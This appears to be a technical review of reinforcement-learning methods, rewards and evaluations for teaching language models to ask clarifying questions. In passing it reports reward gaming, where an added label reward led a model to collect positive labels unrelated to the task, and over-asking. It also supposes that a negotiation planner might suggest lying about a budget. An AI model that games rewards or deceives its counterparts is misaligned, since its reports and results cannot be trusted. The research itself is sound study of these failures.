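These are final scores with 64 attempts per problem in training. The gains from hints are small, and each AIME has only 30 problems. Increasing the attempts from 16 to 64 helped more than the hints did, raising the unprepared model's AIME 2025 score from 54.3% to 60.5%.

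SFT on hinted solutions worked for Wu and colleagues but failed in *POPE*, probably because the model in *POPE* also had to imitate the human-written beginning. Wu and colleagues train only on text that the model wrote itself, and they found that SFT on the raw human solutions gave much worse results. Their problems were also easier on average. Q-priming resembles their approach but uses the teacher's private information instead of the hint.

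### Starting with easier tasks

When no rollout earns any reward, changing the tasks may work better than changing the algorithm. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find the path from the centre of a graph to a particular end point. The graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never succeeded.

Four runs, one with ordinary reinforcement learning and three with methods meant for sparse rewards, all stayed at zero. Two of the sparse-reward methods give credit to individual steps by measuring how much each step changes the chance of success. If no attempt succeeds, no step changes that chance, so there is nothing to learn from. The third method rewards at least one success in several attempts, so it also has nothing to learn from when every attempt fails.

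Prakash and Buvanesh then had the steps judged by stronger models, which could solve 65% or 85% of the graphs. About half of the steps or more received some credit. Despite this frequent feedback, the trained model learned nothing useful, probably because the judges solved the graphs in ways it couldn't follow. It often ended up repeating characters.

Adding an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem, without any change to the algorithm. The choice of easier graph mattered:

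| Easier graphs added | What the model learned | Solved the hard graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| Two branches of five nodes | To explore two branches and then answer | No |
| Five branches of two nodes | To look up the answer in the list of connections | No |
| Five branches of five nodes | To search branches and backtrack | Yes |
| All three kinds | To search graphs of every size | Yes |

The first two kinds have shortcuts that fail on larger graphs. Developers often can't tell in advance which easy tasks have this flaw, but the last row suggests that they can include all the easy tasks they have. A model trained only on the graphs with five branches of five nodes could already solve 65% of the hard ones, so most of the skill carried over. SFT on a stronger model's solutions also worked on this task, although Prakash and Buvanesh warn that it ties later training to the style of those solutions.

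These results seem to conflict with ray interference, where easy problems held back hard ones. This is probably because small and large graphs need the same procedure, while two maths problems may have little in common. If so, an easy task helps when it rewards the behaviour that the hard one needs.

For clarifying questions, an easy task is a request where a guess almost never works and one question gets the missing information, such as "translate this" with no language given. Requests with a missing goal may be a good place to start, since the agents that Huang and colleagues tested asked about missing goals far more often than about missing constraints. But if every easy request lacks the same fact, the model may learn a stock question, much as it learned to explore only two branches. The mix should vary what information is missing and how much.

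### What each substitute requires

The methods differ in how much the developer has to know in advance.

| Substitute | What the developer supplies | Where it might help in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions during training | A known target behaviour | Clarifying questions and familiar tutoring moves |
| Hints, during training or for SFT | A reference solution, or a conversation that went well | Tasks where the model asks but then fails to use the reply |
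| Easier tasks | Simpler tasks that need the same behaviour | Requests where direct answers almost never succeed |
| Prompts rewritten after failures | A second model that can diagnose them | Long conversations with visible mistakes |
| Strategies written by the model | A model that can plan | Negotiation and tutoring |
| Bonus for unusual representations | Access to hidden states | Early training, when most attempts look alike |

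The last three methods need neither a target behaviour nor a reference solution, so they can find a strategy that nobody specified. Easier tasks can also do this, but the developer needs some idea of what the hard task requires before choosing them.

This freedom has little value for clarifying questions, because developers already know the behaviour they want. A training-time instruction takes little effort and uses the model's existing ability to ask, so it is the first substitute for example conversations to try. Every group should also include rollouts without the instruction, so that the behaviour carries over to conversations that lack it.

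Open search is better suited to tutoring. A developer may want students to learn more without knowing whether a counterexample, a simpler problem or a pause would help a particular student. But open search also lets a model find strategies that the developer would have ruled out. In a negotiation, for example, a planner looking for a new approach may well suggest lying about its budget.

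## Rewarding questions for the information they bring

An instruction in the training prompt can make a model ask questions, but the questions still have to lead to reward. The household robot that Ramrakhya and colleagues trained with a subgoal reward asked many questions, but they helped little.

Training can therefore fail either because the policy doesn't sample questions or because the questions it samples receive no credit. A developer can tell which by counting the questions in the training rollouts. If there are hardly any, the model needs seeding or a substitute for it. If there are plenty, but conversations with questions score no better than those without, sampling more of them won't help.

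### When ignored replies hide good questions

A question can fail to help because it was a poor question or because the model ignored the reply. Suppose a model asks every laptop buyer one question. The question is useful with probability *q*, and the model uses the reply with probability *u*. A guess succeeds 25% of the time, and a recommendation that uses a useful reply always succeeds. The average reward is then

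$$0.25 + 0.75\,q\,u$$

If *q* and *u* are both 0.1, doubling the share of useful questions raises the average reward by only 0.0075. If the model always used the replies, the same change would add 0.075. Likewise, learning to use replies adds little to the reward while nine in ten questions are useless.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this *information self-locking* in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. In their main tasks, the prompt requires the model to alternate rounds of asking a question and updating its estimate of the answer, so a shortage of questions can't explain the failures they found.

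They define two measures, both in terms of the probability that a belief gives to the truth, such as what the buyer really wants the laptop for. The first measures the questions. It is the amount by which this probability would rise over the conversation if an ideal reasoner received the replies. With four equally likely uses, "What will you use it for?" takes an ideal reasoner from 25% to 100%, a gain of 0.75. "Is it for video editing?" gains only 0.25 on average. The second measure, *belief tracking*, adds up the increases in the model's own belief in the truth. If the reply to the open question moves the model only from 25% to 35%, its belief tracking is 0.10. (Decreases don't count, so a model that wavers can still score well.)

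Since nobody can read a language model's beliefs directly, the experiments use proxies for them. In MediQ, a medical test, the model questions a simulated patient and gives each of four possible answers a score between 0 and 1. Zou and colleagues count the new clinical facts each question brings out, and track the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score among the other three.

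Researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using PPO and an outcome reward. The reward rose, but the questions did not become more informative and sometimes got worse, while belief tracking improved only a little. The researchers then kept the questions fixed and replaced the model's belief updates with those of hand-written rules or a stronger model. With this change, question quality correlated much more strongly with the final reward. The model's poor use of the replies had weakened the training signal for asking good questions.

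In another test on MediQ, they replaced every patient reply with "Unknown".

| | Real replies | All replies "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Training raised the score by about 20 points with real replies and by 25 points without them. The model evidently got better at answering from the opening description, and the replies contributed half as much as before. It also kept to its first judgement more consistently, with its consistency score rising from 78.7 to 92.8.

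This doesn't prove that the model became worse at using replies. A model that can answer more cases from the opening description has less to gain from replies, and a series of "Unknown" replies may have confused the untrained model. But the test shows that a model's score can rise without the model getting better at asking questions, and it takes little enough compute to run on any question-asking model.

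The theorem in the paper concerns models for which both measures are low. One update can improve such a model's questions by at most an amount proportional to its current level of belief tracking, and can improve its belief tracking by at most an amount proportional to a weighted sum of the two measures. The model therefore needs a minimum number of updates to escape this low range, and each halving of its starting level adds about the same number to that minimum. Escape is still possible, but the theorem doesn't predict how many updates it will actually take.

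The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the average progress from any single question cannot exceed a constant times the model's overall belief tracking. This nearly assumes that good questions earn little when the model handles replies badly. The experiments with fixed questions are better evidence for that effect.

### Shifting credit within a conversation

As a remedy, Zou and colleagues propose AREW, which labels individual steps as good or bad and shifts credit from the bad ones to the good ones. A question gets +1 if it brings out new evidence and −1 if it doesn't. In a troubleshooting task, the label is +1 when the simulated customer answers yes, 0 for no, and −1 for "Unknown". Belief updates get their own labels, which in most tasks depend on whether the model moved towards the truth.

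If a conversation has *n*₊ steps with positive labels and *n*₋ with negative ones, the advantage of step *t* becomes

$$\hat{A}_t = A_t + \lambda u_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{cases} 1/n_+ & \text{if the label is } +1 \\ -1/n_- & \text{if the label is } -1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose three questions to a patient bring out new symptoms and a fourth gets no useful reply. The first three each gain λ/3 and the fourth loses λ. The corrections add up to zero, so a model can't collect more credit just by asking more questions. The formula needs at least one step of each kind, however. A conversation in which every question fails gets no correction, so the method still depends on the model asking a useful question now and then.

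The table shows final scores on three of the seven main tasks. In the film task, the model has to work out how much a user cares about each attribute of a film by asking for comparisons on three attributes at a time.

| Task | Model | Outcome reward only | With labels for questions | With labels for questions and belief updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film preferences | Qwen-2.5-7B | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
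| Film preferences | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| MediQ | Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| MediQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |

Scores were higher than with outcome-only PPO in all 28 comparisons, though one gain was only 0.4 points. Labelling only the questions also improved belief tracking, which is consistent with questioning and belief tracking each having limited the other.

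The stand-in measures improved too, but they closely resemble the labels used in training. As a more independent check, the researchers had GPT-5 grade the conversations with a rubric. On the film task, the score for Qwen's questions rose from 0.18 to 0.67. On MediQ, the score for questions rose only from 0.28 to 0.34, while the score for belief tracking rose from 0.36 to 0.67, so most of the benefit there came from better use of the replies.

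Zou and colleagues also flipped some of the labels at random. Qwen's score on the film task fell from 80.3 to 40.0 with 10% of labels flipped, but only to 65.0 with 20% flipped. Flipping half the labels leaves no information in them, so the theory predicts no benefit, but Qwen scored 30.3, which is 12 points higher than with outcome-only training. Scores on this task probably vary by ten points or more between runs. Variation of that size can't explain the 62-point gain from unflipped labels, but it makes the gains of 7 to 11 points on MediQ less certain.

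A simpler design would add the labels to the reward. With accurate labels, this worked almost as well on the film task, scoring 73.7, but it was less robust to wrong labels. When the researchers changed 30% of the negative labels to positive, the model with the added reward produced 5.9 times as much positively labelled text as negatively labelled text and scored 23.3. With AREW, the ratio was 1.6 and the score was 30.7. The added reward had taught the model to collect positive labels even though they no longer had much to do with solving the task.

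AREW also helped in a customer-service test where both the model and the simulated customer can carry out repairs. With outcome-only training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. It solved some tasks this way but did poorly on those that needed its own tools. Reweighting raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over the same 70 updates.

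### Measuring what a reply adds

AREW needs a rule for labelling each question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) instead calculates a question's value from the correct answer, which the outcome reward already requires. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a model using GRPO, with five rollouts per group and up to three questions per rollout. The main dataset, PACIFIC, contains questions about tables and text in financial reports, and about 16% of these questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the user's intended meaning.

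Let *h* be the conversation up to and including the model's question, *u* the user's reply and *y*\* the correct answer. The *counterfactual information gain* is

$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h)$$

where *P*ref is the probability given by a frozen reference model, which stays the same throughout training. A reply that makes the correct answer more likely gives a positive score. The score resembles the one in *STaR-GATE*, which also uses the original model's probability of an ideal answer, but it applies to each question rather than to the whole conversation. Li and colleagues limit it to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiply it by 0.3.

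A second reward, for deciding correctly whether to ask, depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous.

| Request | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

This bonus is added to the outcome reward, an F1 score between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the answer's words match those of the correct answer.

In one PACIFIC example, the user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user means the end of 2019, when the amount was 73,260. An untrained model asked for "more context", got only a restatement of the question, and answered 131,028. The trained model asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and answered correctly.

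Suppose the reference model gives 73,260 a probability of 30% without the reply and 90% after learning the year. The information gain is log 3, or 1.10, and the reward for the question is 0.33. If the restatement leaves the probability at 30%, the reward for the vague question is zero. The bonus, by contrast, is 0.3 for either question, given at the end of the conversation. The model that asked about the year also gets 1 for its answer, while the model that asked the vague question gets little or nothing for its answer.

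Freezing the reference model was essential. When the researchers used the current policy to calculate information gain, the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87.3% with the frozen model. F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607, lower than in a run without information gain. They attribute this to the policy scoring its own questions, which keeps changing the standard it has to meet.

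### Which reward made the model ask

Li and colleagues then removed the extra rewards one at a time. All the runs used Qwen2.5-7B and began with SFT on about 1,300 example conversations.

| Training | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests | F1 of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| SFT, then outcome reward alone | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| With information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
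| With bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| With information gain and bonus | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

With the outcome reward alone, the answers improved by about 10 points even though the model rarely asked questions, so most of the gain must have come from better direct answers. The model took the same shortcut on MediQ.

Information gain alone had little effect on how often the model asked, because CIGAsk standardises the information gains within a group, comparing questions only with other questions. If a group contains a single question, its information gain equals the average, so it gets an advantage of zero from information gain, however useful it was. Information gain can therefore favour good questions over bad ones, but it can't directly favour asking over answering. The rate of asking probably doubled because better questions led to more correct answers.

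On an ambiguous request, the bonus makes asking worth 0.6 more than answering directly. If asking would otherwise raise F1 by 0.3, the reward difference *D* in the two-action model rises from 0.3 to 0.9, which cuts the learning time by two thirds. The bonus also provides a signal when all the answers in a group score the same, as long as at least one rollout contains a question and at least one doesn't.

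But the bonus can teach a model to ask without teaching it to use the reply. When tested on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the versions with and without information gain learned to ask at similar rates, but in the version without it, the F1 of answers that followed a question fell to nearly zero.

Each result comes from a single run with one random seed, so small differences mean little. F1 was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. This uneven pattern is more likely to be noise than a smooth effect of bonus size. The difference in how often the model asks questions, 17.1% versus 76.3%, is too large to dismiss, but more runs are needed to support the claim that the two rewards together produce better answers than either alone.

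The user simulator also matters, because a wrong reply makes a good question look useless or harmful. Results with Qwen2.5-7B as the user were close to those with GPT-4o, but with Qwen2.5-3B the model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. When the researchers checked eight conversations by hand, the smaller simulator's replies matched the user's real meaning in only one.

### Examples that did not make the model ask

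The first row of the table shows that seeding can fail. The 1,300 examples came from conversations with clarifying questions, but after training on them, the model asked none in 1,952 test requests. Before this training, it asked questions on 32.9% of ambiguous requests and 41.0% of clear ones when a prompt let it choose at each turn whether to ask. The prompts differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but SFT seems to have made the model ask fewer questions.

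Yet reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 87.3%, which would hardly be possible if the model never asked questions during training. One likely reason it did ask is that training used a sampling temperature of 1. If the test always took the most likely continuation, a 20% chance of asking would appear as zero. Even a much lower rate would have given training some questions to reinforce. Training had 300 updates, each with 32 requests and five rollouts per request, or 48,000 rollouts in total. At a rate of one in a thousand, about 48 of them would contain a question. The training prompt also helped because it included an instruction to clarify "if ambiguous".

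Li and colleagues don't report a run without SFT, so we can't tell whether the examples helped. They may have taught the model the tags that mark a question without making it choose to ask. The result shows that example conversations may not raise the starting rate, so developers should measure it again after SFT, under training conditions.

It also shows that having some questions in the rollouts isn't enough. All four reinforcement learning runs started from the same examples, but the final rate of asking on ambiguous requests varied tenfold with the reward. To a developer who had tried only the outcome reward, the result would have looked like a failure of exploration, although changing the reward fixed it.

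### Rewarding replies that change the model's next step

Both CIGAsk rewards need labelled data. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a reward that needs neither a correct answer nor an ambiguity label. After each reply, they calculate the log-probability of the model's next message, then repeat the calculation with the reply replaced by "No information found." The difference, averaged over the tokens of the next message, is the reward for the turn that prompted the reply.

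This measures a reply's influence rather than its correctness, so a misleading reply can change the model's next step as much as a helpful one. The method also depends on the current policy, so it doesn't fully avoid self-locking. If the model doesn't use the replies, its next message is about equally likely with or without them, and even an excellent question gets almost no reward. AREW and CIGAsk avoid this weakness because AREW's question labels depend only on the reply, and CIGAsk needs only the frozen model to understand the reply.

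InfoPO reduces the weight of the information reward when the outcome rewards in a group differ, so that the model keeps working towards the task. The weight is highest when the outcome rewards are all the same, because the model would learn nothing from such a group under GRPO. Early in training, the outcome rewards were all the same in 31 to 42% of groups on two sets of tasks, and in 76 to 81% on a customer-service benchmark.

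Kong and colleagues used no SFT. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.481 across 13 measures after training with InfoPO, 0.416 after training with the *UserRL* method, and 0.326 with no training. It averaged 0.319 when trained on the information reward alone, so changing its decisions more often did not by itself make the model more successful.

These runs also weaken the case for SFT in the *UserRL* environments. On trip planning, the *UserRL* method without SFT raised the score from 0.277 to 0.538, about as high as the 0.51 that Qian and colleagues reached with SFT. The untrained model scored only 0.14 in Qian and colleagues' version of the test, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Both sets of prompts included asking a question among the available actions. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that no reward of this kind can help if every sampled conversation is useless.

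### Rewarding questions from a checklist

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) guide the model's behavior much more directly. They remove facts from exam questions and keep a checklist of what is missing. During training, a judge model compares each of the model's questions with the checklist. A question that covers the whole list scores 1.0, one that covers part of it scores 0.8, and an irrelevant one scores −0.8. Answering before the last turn scores −2.0, whether the answer is right or wrong. On the last turn, a correct answer scores 1.0, a wrong one scores −1.0, and another question scores −2.0.

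They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with these rewards and tested it on AskBench, their own benchmark, where the model has three turns. Accuracy on questions with missing facts rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The model obtained every missing fact before answering in 67.9% of the conversations that reached an answer, up from 21.4%. SFT on example conversations raised accuracy to only 42.5% and hurt the model's performance on health conversations.

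Average accuracy also rose on the complete versions of the same four kinds of exam question, from 55.7% to 74.3%, so some of the gain in accuracy did not come from asking questions. The increase in facts obtained is better evidence that the model learned to ask.

Like DialogGRPO's reward for newly revealed facts, the checklist rewards a useful question as soon as the model asks it, even if the model then gets the answer wrong. This avoids the problem that ignored replies cause in outcome-only training. However, every training request needs its own checklist. Zhao and colleagues can produce these automatically because they are the ones who removed the facts, but real users' incomplete requests don't come with a list of what is missing.

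### The cost of asking too often

All of these methods can make a model ask when it shouldn't. After training with CIGAsk, Qwen2.5-7B asked on 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so roughly 61% of the requests on which the model asked were clear. With the same method, Gemma-2-9B asked on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, so over-asking is not inevitable.

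The AskBench models did worse on clear requests in IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks. Qwen answered all the clear tasks directly before training but only 62.5% afterwards, or 50.0% in a version trained to correct users' false claims. The published rates are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests there were only eight clear tasks. Still, some decline is to be expected, because the reward penalizes every early answer and every training example has something missing or wrong.

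A model can also ask too vaguely. Kong and colleagues examined the 10% of customer service turns that earned the highest information reward. Questions about a specific missing detail made up 58.8% of these turns, and generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?" made up 12.4%. When the researchers stopped reducing the weight of the information reward, specific questions fell to 32.3%, generic ones rose to 31.2%, and the average conversation lengthened from 10.4 turns to 13.5. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats this as a general problem with added rewards, since each one gives the policy something new to exploit.

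### Whether a bonus specifies the strategy

If a developer rewards questions directly, it is debatable whether the model has discovered anything. The four methods differ in how much they leave the model to work out. InfoPO rewards any action whose result changes the model's next step, whether that action is a question, a search or a database query. AREW and the information gain in CIGAsk reward questions that bring useful evidence, but let the model choose their subject and wording. The CIGAsk bonus also specifies when to ask, and the AskBench checklist specifies what to ask about as well.

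The CIGAsk bonus can favour asking even when a direct answer would do better on the task. Suppose a direct answer to an ambiguous request scores 0.9, because most users mean the same thing, and asking leads to an answer that scores 0.4. With the bonus, asking earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.6, so training favours the question. The high rate of asking is therefore evidence that the model learned to follow the dataset's labels, but only weak evidence that it learned when a question helps. The best measure of unaided discovery in this experiment is the 8.7% that the outcome reward produced, though even those runs had examples and a prompt that mentioned asking.

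This may not matter much for an ordinary assistant, and a bonus is a reasonable way to get a model to ask clarifying questions if the labels are good. A bonus is less suitable for tutoring or negotiation, where the value of a move depends on the other person and nobody can label in advance the right moment to make it.

A bonus also has the drawback of changing what counts as success for as long as it remains in the reward. Example conversations only change where training starts, so later training can move away from them if they turn out to be unhelpful. A developer could use the bonus until the model asks questions regularly, then remove it and continue with the outcome reward alone. If the model kept asking about ambiguous requests and stopped asking about clear ones, it would be asking because the questions lead to better answers.

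## Checking that the learned strategy holds and is used at the right time

If the model keeps asking questions after a developer removes the bonus for asking, that is a good sign, but it is only one test. A fuller check includes how often the model asks on ambiguous and on clear requests, how many questions it asks, how much it learns from the replies, whether its final answers improve, whether the behaviour lasts through training, and what happens with real users.

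### A game with a price on each question

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Ibrahim Khebour and Nikhil Krishnaswamy use a game in which they can measure most of these things exactly. A customer in a shop asks something like "What size is that jacket?", and the model has to work out which object the customer means. It sees the conversation and a list of candidate objects with their brand, price and position, but not their colour. On each turn it either asks about one attribute or names an object, which ends the game. The customer is scripted and always replies truthfully. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. The model can ask at most three questions.

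Suppose two candidates remain, and the likelier one is right with probability *p*. Guessing earns 2*p* − 1 on average. If a question has a chance *s* of telling the two apart, asking it and then answering earns

$$s + (1-s)(2p-1) - 0.1$$

which is more than guessing earns when

$$s\,(1-p) > 0.05$$

With two equally likely candidates, a guess earns 0 on average, and a question that is sure to separate them earns 0.9. A question with only an 11% chance of separating them is still barely worth asking. If a question is sure to separate the candidates, the model should ask it unless it is already 95% certain of the answer. When only one candidate remains, a question lowers the reward by 0.1 without helping.

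These thresholds depend on the penalty the researchers chose for asking a question. With a penalty of 0.5, the model should ask a perfect question only when it is less than 75% certain. If the penalty is too low, the model will therefore ask too many questions, as the household robot did, even if training works perfectly.

### Asking on the right requests

The first test must measure how often the model asks questions on clear and ambiguous requests separately, because a model that asks about everything never misses an ambiguous request. Khebour and Krishnaswamy first told an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only that it was a shopping assistant. It asked questions on 51.9% of the clear requests and asked no questions on 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 when they prompted it to answer immediately.

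The 51.9% is misleading, though, because the researchers counted any reply that ended with a question mark or began with a question word. On their development set, 368 first replies fit this rule, but 234 of them were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. Only six asked which object the customer meant. Even if all six were replies to ambiguous requests, they would account for less than 2% of those requests, about the same rate as for ordinary chat models. Anyone running this test should read a sample of the questions before trusting the count.

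The researchers then used SFT to teach the model to imitate an oracle, a program that knows which object the customer means. The oracle asks about the attribute that best splits the remaining candidates, and answers when only one candidate is left. After this training, the model asked a question whenever a request was ambiguous and never when it was clear, and it scored 0.938.

This perfect record is weak evidence that the model can notice ambiguity. Each clear request comes with a list of one candidate, so the model only has to check the list's length. A request like "recommend a laptop" can't come with a list of everything it might mean.

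Gaps in a task are harder to notice when they appear only as the work proceeds. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 software and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps and contradictions when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had just the task description. A test that stops after the opening request would miss most of the questions such a model asks.

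Trinh and colleagues also score each question. Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves, and their Ask-F1 score combines the two. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. However, every task has something missing, so the test set also needs complete requests to check whether an agent avoids asking questions when nothing is missing.

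### What the replies are worth, and when to stop

The list of candidates makes a reply's value easy to measure. A reply that halves the number of equally likely candidates provides 1 bit of information. The untrained model's questions yielded 0.13 bits on average, and 87.5% of them ruled out no candidates. After SFT, the average was 1.54 bits, and only 1.5% ruled out no candidates. In an open conversation, a count of new facts or CIGAsk's information gain can replace this measure.

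The next test compares the number of questions the model asks with the number it needs, which the oracle provides. The table includes two reinforcement learning methods besides GRPO. ArCHer trains a second network to estimate the value of each message, and BACE is the researchers' own method. All three started from the SFT model, and their scores are averages over five random seeds.

| | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | ArCHer | BACE |
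|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.486 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.940 |
| F1 for whether to ask at all | 0.218 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Asks the right number, one needed | 15.5% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Asks the right number, two needed | 4.9% | 89.1% | 70.2% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Asks the right number, three or more needed | 6.2% | 66.7% | 35.0% | 34.2% | 83.3% |

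GRPO and ArCHer made the model worse at asking second and third questions. The average reward hardly shows this, because only 9% of the test requests need more than one question. The F1 score doesn't show it at all, because it only measures whether the model asked any questions.

### How one run lost its second question

Most of GRPO's decline came from one of the five seeds. After about 8,000 of 11,035 training requests, that model stopped asking second questions. By the end, it answered after a single question on 84% of the requests that needed more, and its reward was 0.881. The other four models averaged about 0.937, nearly the same as SFT.

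GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be partly responsible. Suppose a group has four rollouts, and two candidates remain after the first question. In three rollouts, the model asks a second question and earns 0.8. In the fourth, it guesses and earns 0.9 if right or −1.1 if wrong.

| Fourth rollout | Reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses right | 0.9 | +1.73 | +0.075 |
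| Guesses wrong | −1.1 | −1.73 | −1.425 |

A lucky guess saves 0.1 and an unlucky one loses 1.9, but after the division they count equally. If half the guesses are right, the two effects cancel, and training on these groups does not favour asking the second question. If the model guesses slightly better than chance, training favours guessing. Khebour and Krishnaswamy did not test this explanation, but a developer could do so by repeating the run without the division.

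A worse failure may have occurred on the smaller development set, where the F1 for whether to ask averages 0.800 across the five GRPO seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.447. Four seeds with perfect scores and one that never asks would give exactly these numbers. But on the main test set, all five seeds asked on every ambiguous request. A model is very unlikely to do that on one set and never ask on the other, so at least one of the two results is probably wrong.

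### A separate chooser

In BACE, the frozen SFT model writes one question and one answer at each turn, and a small trained chooser picks whichever it estimates has the higher value. Reinforcement learning can therefore change when the system asks a question, but not how well it writes questions.

The chooser first learned from 150 training requests. At each point in these games, the researchers played out both options, answering now or asking first, and fit the chooser to the rewards. The average reward was 0.881, but it varied widely between seeds. Reinforcement learning then raised the reward to about 0.940 for every seed, and the five systems made the same decisions on nearly all of the 2,483 test requests.

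The gain of 0.002 over SFT is negligible, so the main advantage is consistency. Unlike GRPO, BACE also has software that works out which candidates are still possible after each reply and gives the result to both the chooser and the question writer. More than 99% of the trained chooser's decisions follow a rule that a programmer could have written in one line: ask while more than one candidate remains.

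Even so, the chooser doesn't prevent bad questions. For one request with 39 candidates, BACE asked which side of the scene the object was on, then whether it was at the top or bottom, then which side again. It then gave a wrong answer with ten candidates left. SFT settled the same request in two questions. The scripted customer never gives a vague or mistaken reply, so the game doesn't test how either system would handle one.

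### Whether the final answer depends on the reply

A model can ignore the replies to its clarifying questions, so developers should score its final answer separately from the questions. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that in multi-turn question answering, answering after the clarification remains the bottleneck.

Researchers also need to know whether the questions caused the improvement. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* by not letting the model ask any. They trained Qwen3-8B to question a simulated user who wanted an image, and rewarded it for the share of missing details its final description recovered. With one question allowed per missing detail, recovery rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. Without questions, it was 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so almost all the gain came from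 the conversation. On MediQ, by contrast, most of the gain remained when every reply was replaced with "Unknown".

Since "Unknown" replies can confuse a model, a second version of the test should swap replies between users who made the same request. If one laptop buyer edits video and the other takes notes, a model that uses the reply should recommend a note-taking laptop to the video editor after the swap. This test needs no correct answer, because the developer only checks whether the recommendation matches the reply.

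M R and colleagues also found that their trained model asked too few questions if it could choose when to stop, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 points. They had trained it with a fixed number of questions, so it had never practised deciding when to stop.

### Catching the loss during training

Logging asking rates by the number of questions needed would have revealed the lost second question. Developers without an oracle can build a test set by removing one, two or three facts from some complete requests and leaving others complete. They should use the same set throughout training and include enough requests in each group. The game has only 48 test requests that need three or more questions, so a difference of ten percentage points in that group is about five requests.

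One training run isn't enough to check that the learned strategy holds. If one run in five loses the behaviour, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and five runs still have a 33% chance. Fixing the random seed doesn't make a run repeatable. In a shorter version of BACE's training, four runs with the same seed ended with rewards between 0.712 and 0.932, because small differences in GPU arithmetic led to different choosers.

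Runs still need to be checked during training, even if they were checked beforehand. The researchers used to stop a run if the chooser asked too often or too rarely after its first stage, or if it often preferred the worse option. They later let eight runs continue whatever the result of this check. The only run that failed it finished with a reward of 0.932, as high as any, while one that passed finished at 0.712.

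The behaviour can also disappear quickly. In one of the short runs, reward fell from 0.926 to 0.500 in a single iteration, recovered to 0.905 two iterations later, then fell to 0.500 again. The chooser's estimates for asking and answering had become nearly equal, so tiny changes reversed its decision. A developer who tested only after the recovery would have approved this model.

Frequent checkpoints allow training to resume from a point before a collapse. When training of the research agent in *Long-MDR* (2026) collapsed, the researchers restored an earlier model and optimiser, increased the entropy bonus and lowered the learning rate by a quarter. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) found that alternating reinforcement learning with SFT was more stable than applying both at once. For clarifying questions, this would mean regularly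 returning to SFT on examples that contain second questions.

Later training can also undo the behaviour. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models on single-turn problems and then let them retry after mistakes. When a model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in nearly 70% of cases. A developer who teaches a model to ask questions and then trains it on single-turn maths should repeat all these tests afterwards.

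### New domains

Some evidence suggests that learning when to ask carries over between tasks. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, −0.1 for each that didn't, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Training on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. However, each test had only 30 tasks, and the two domains were fairly similar because both used the same kind of tool for asking. Cook and colleagues found that learning to use feedback transferred similarly between maths and programming.

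The reward for individual questions favours any question with more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. This could have taught the model to ask too many questions, but its precision rose instead. A developer who reuses this reward should still test the model on complete requests, which the training never included.

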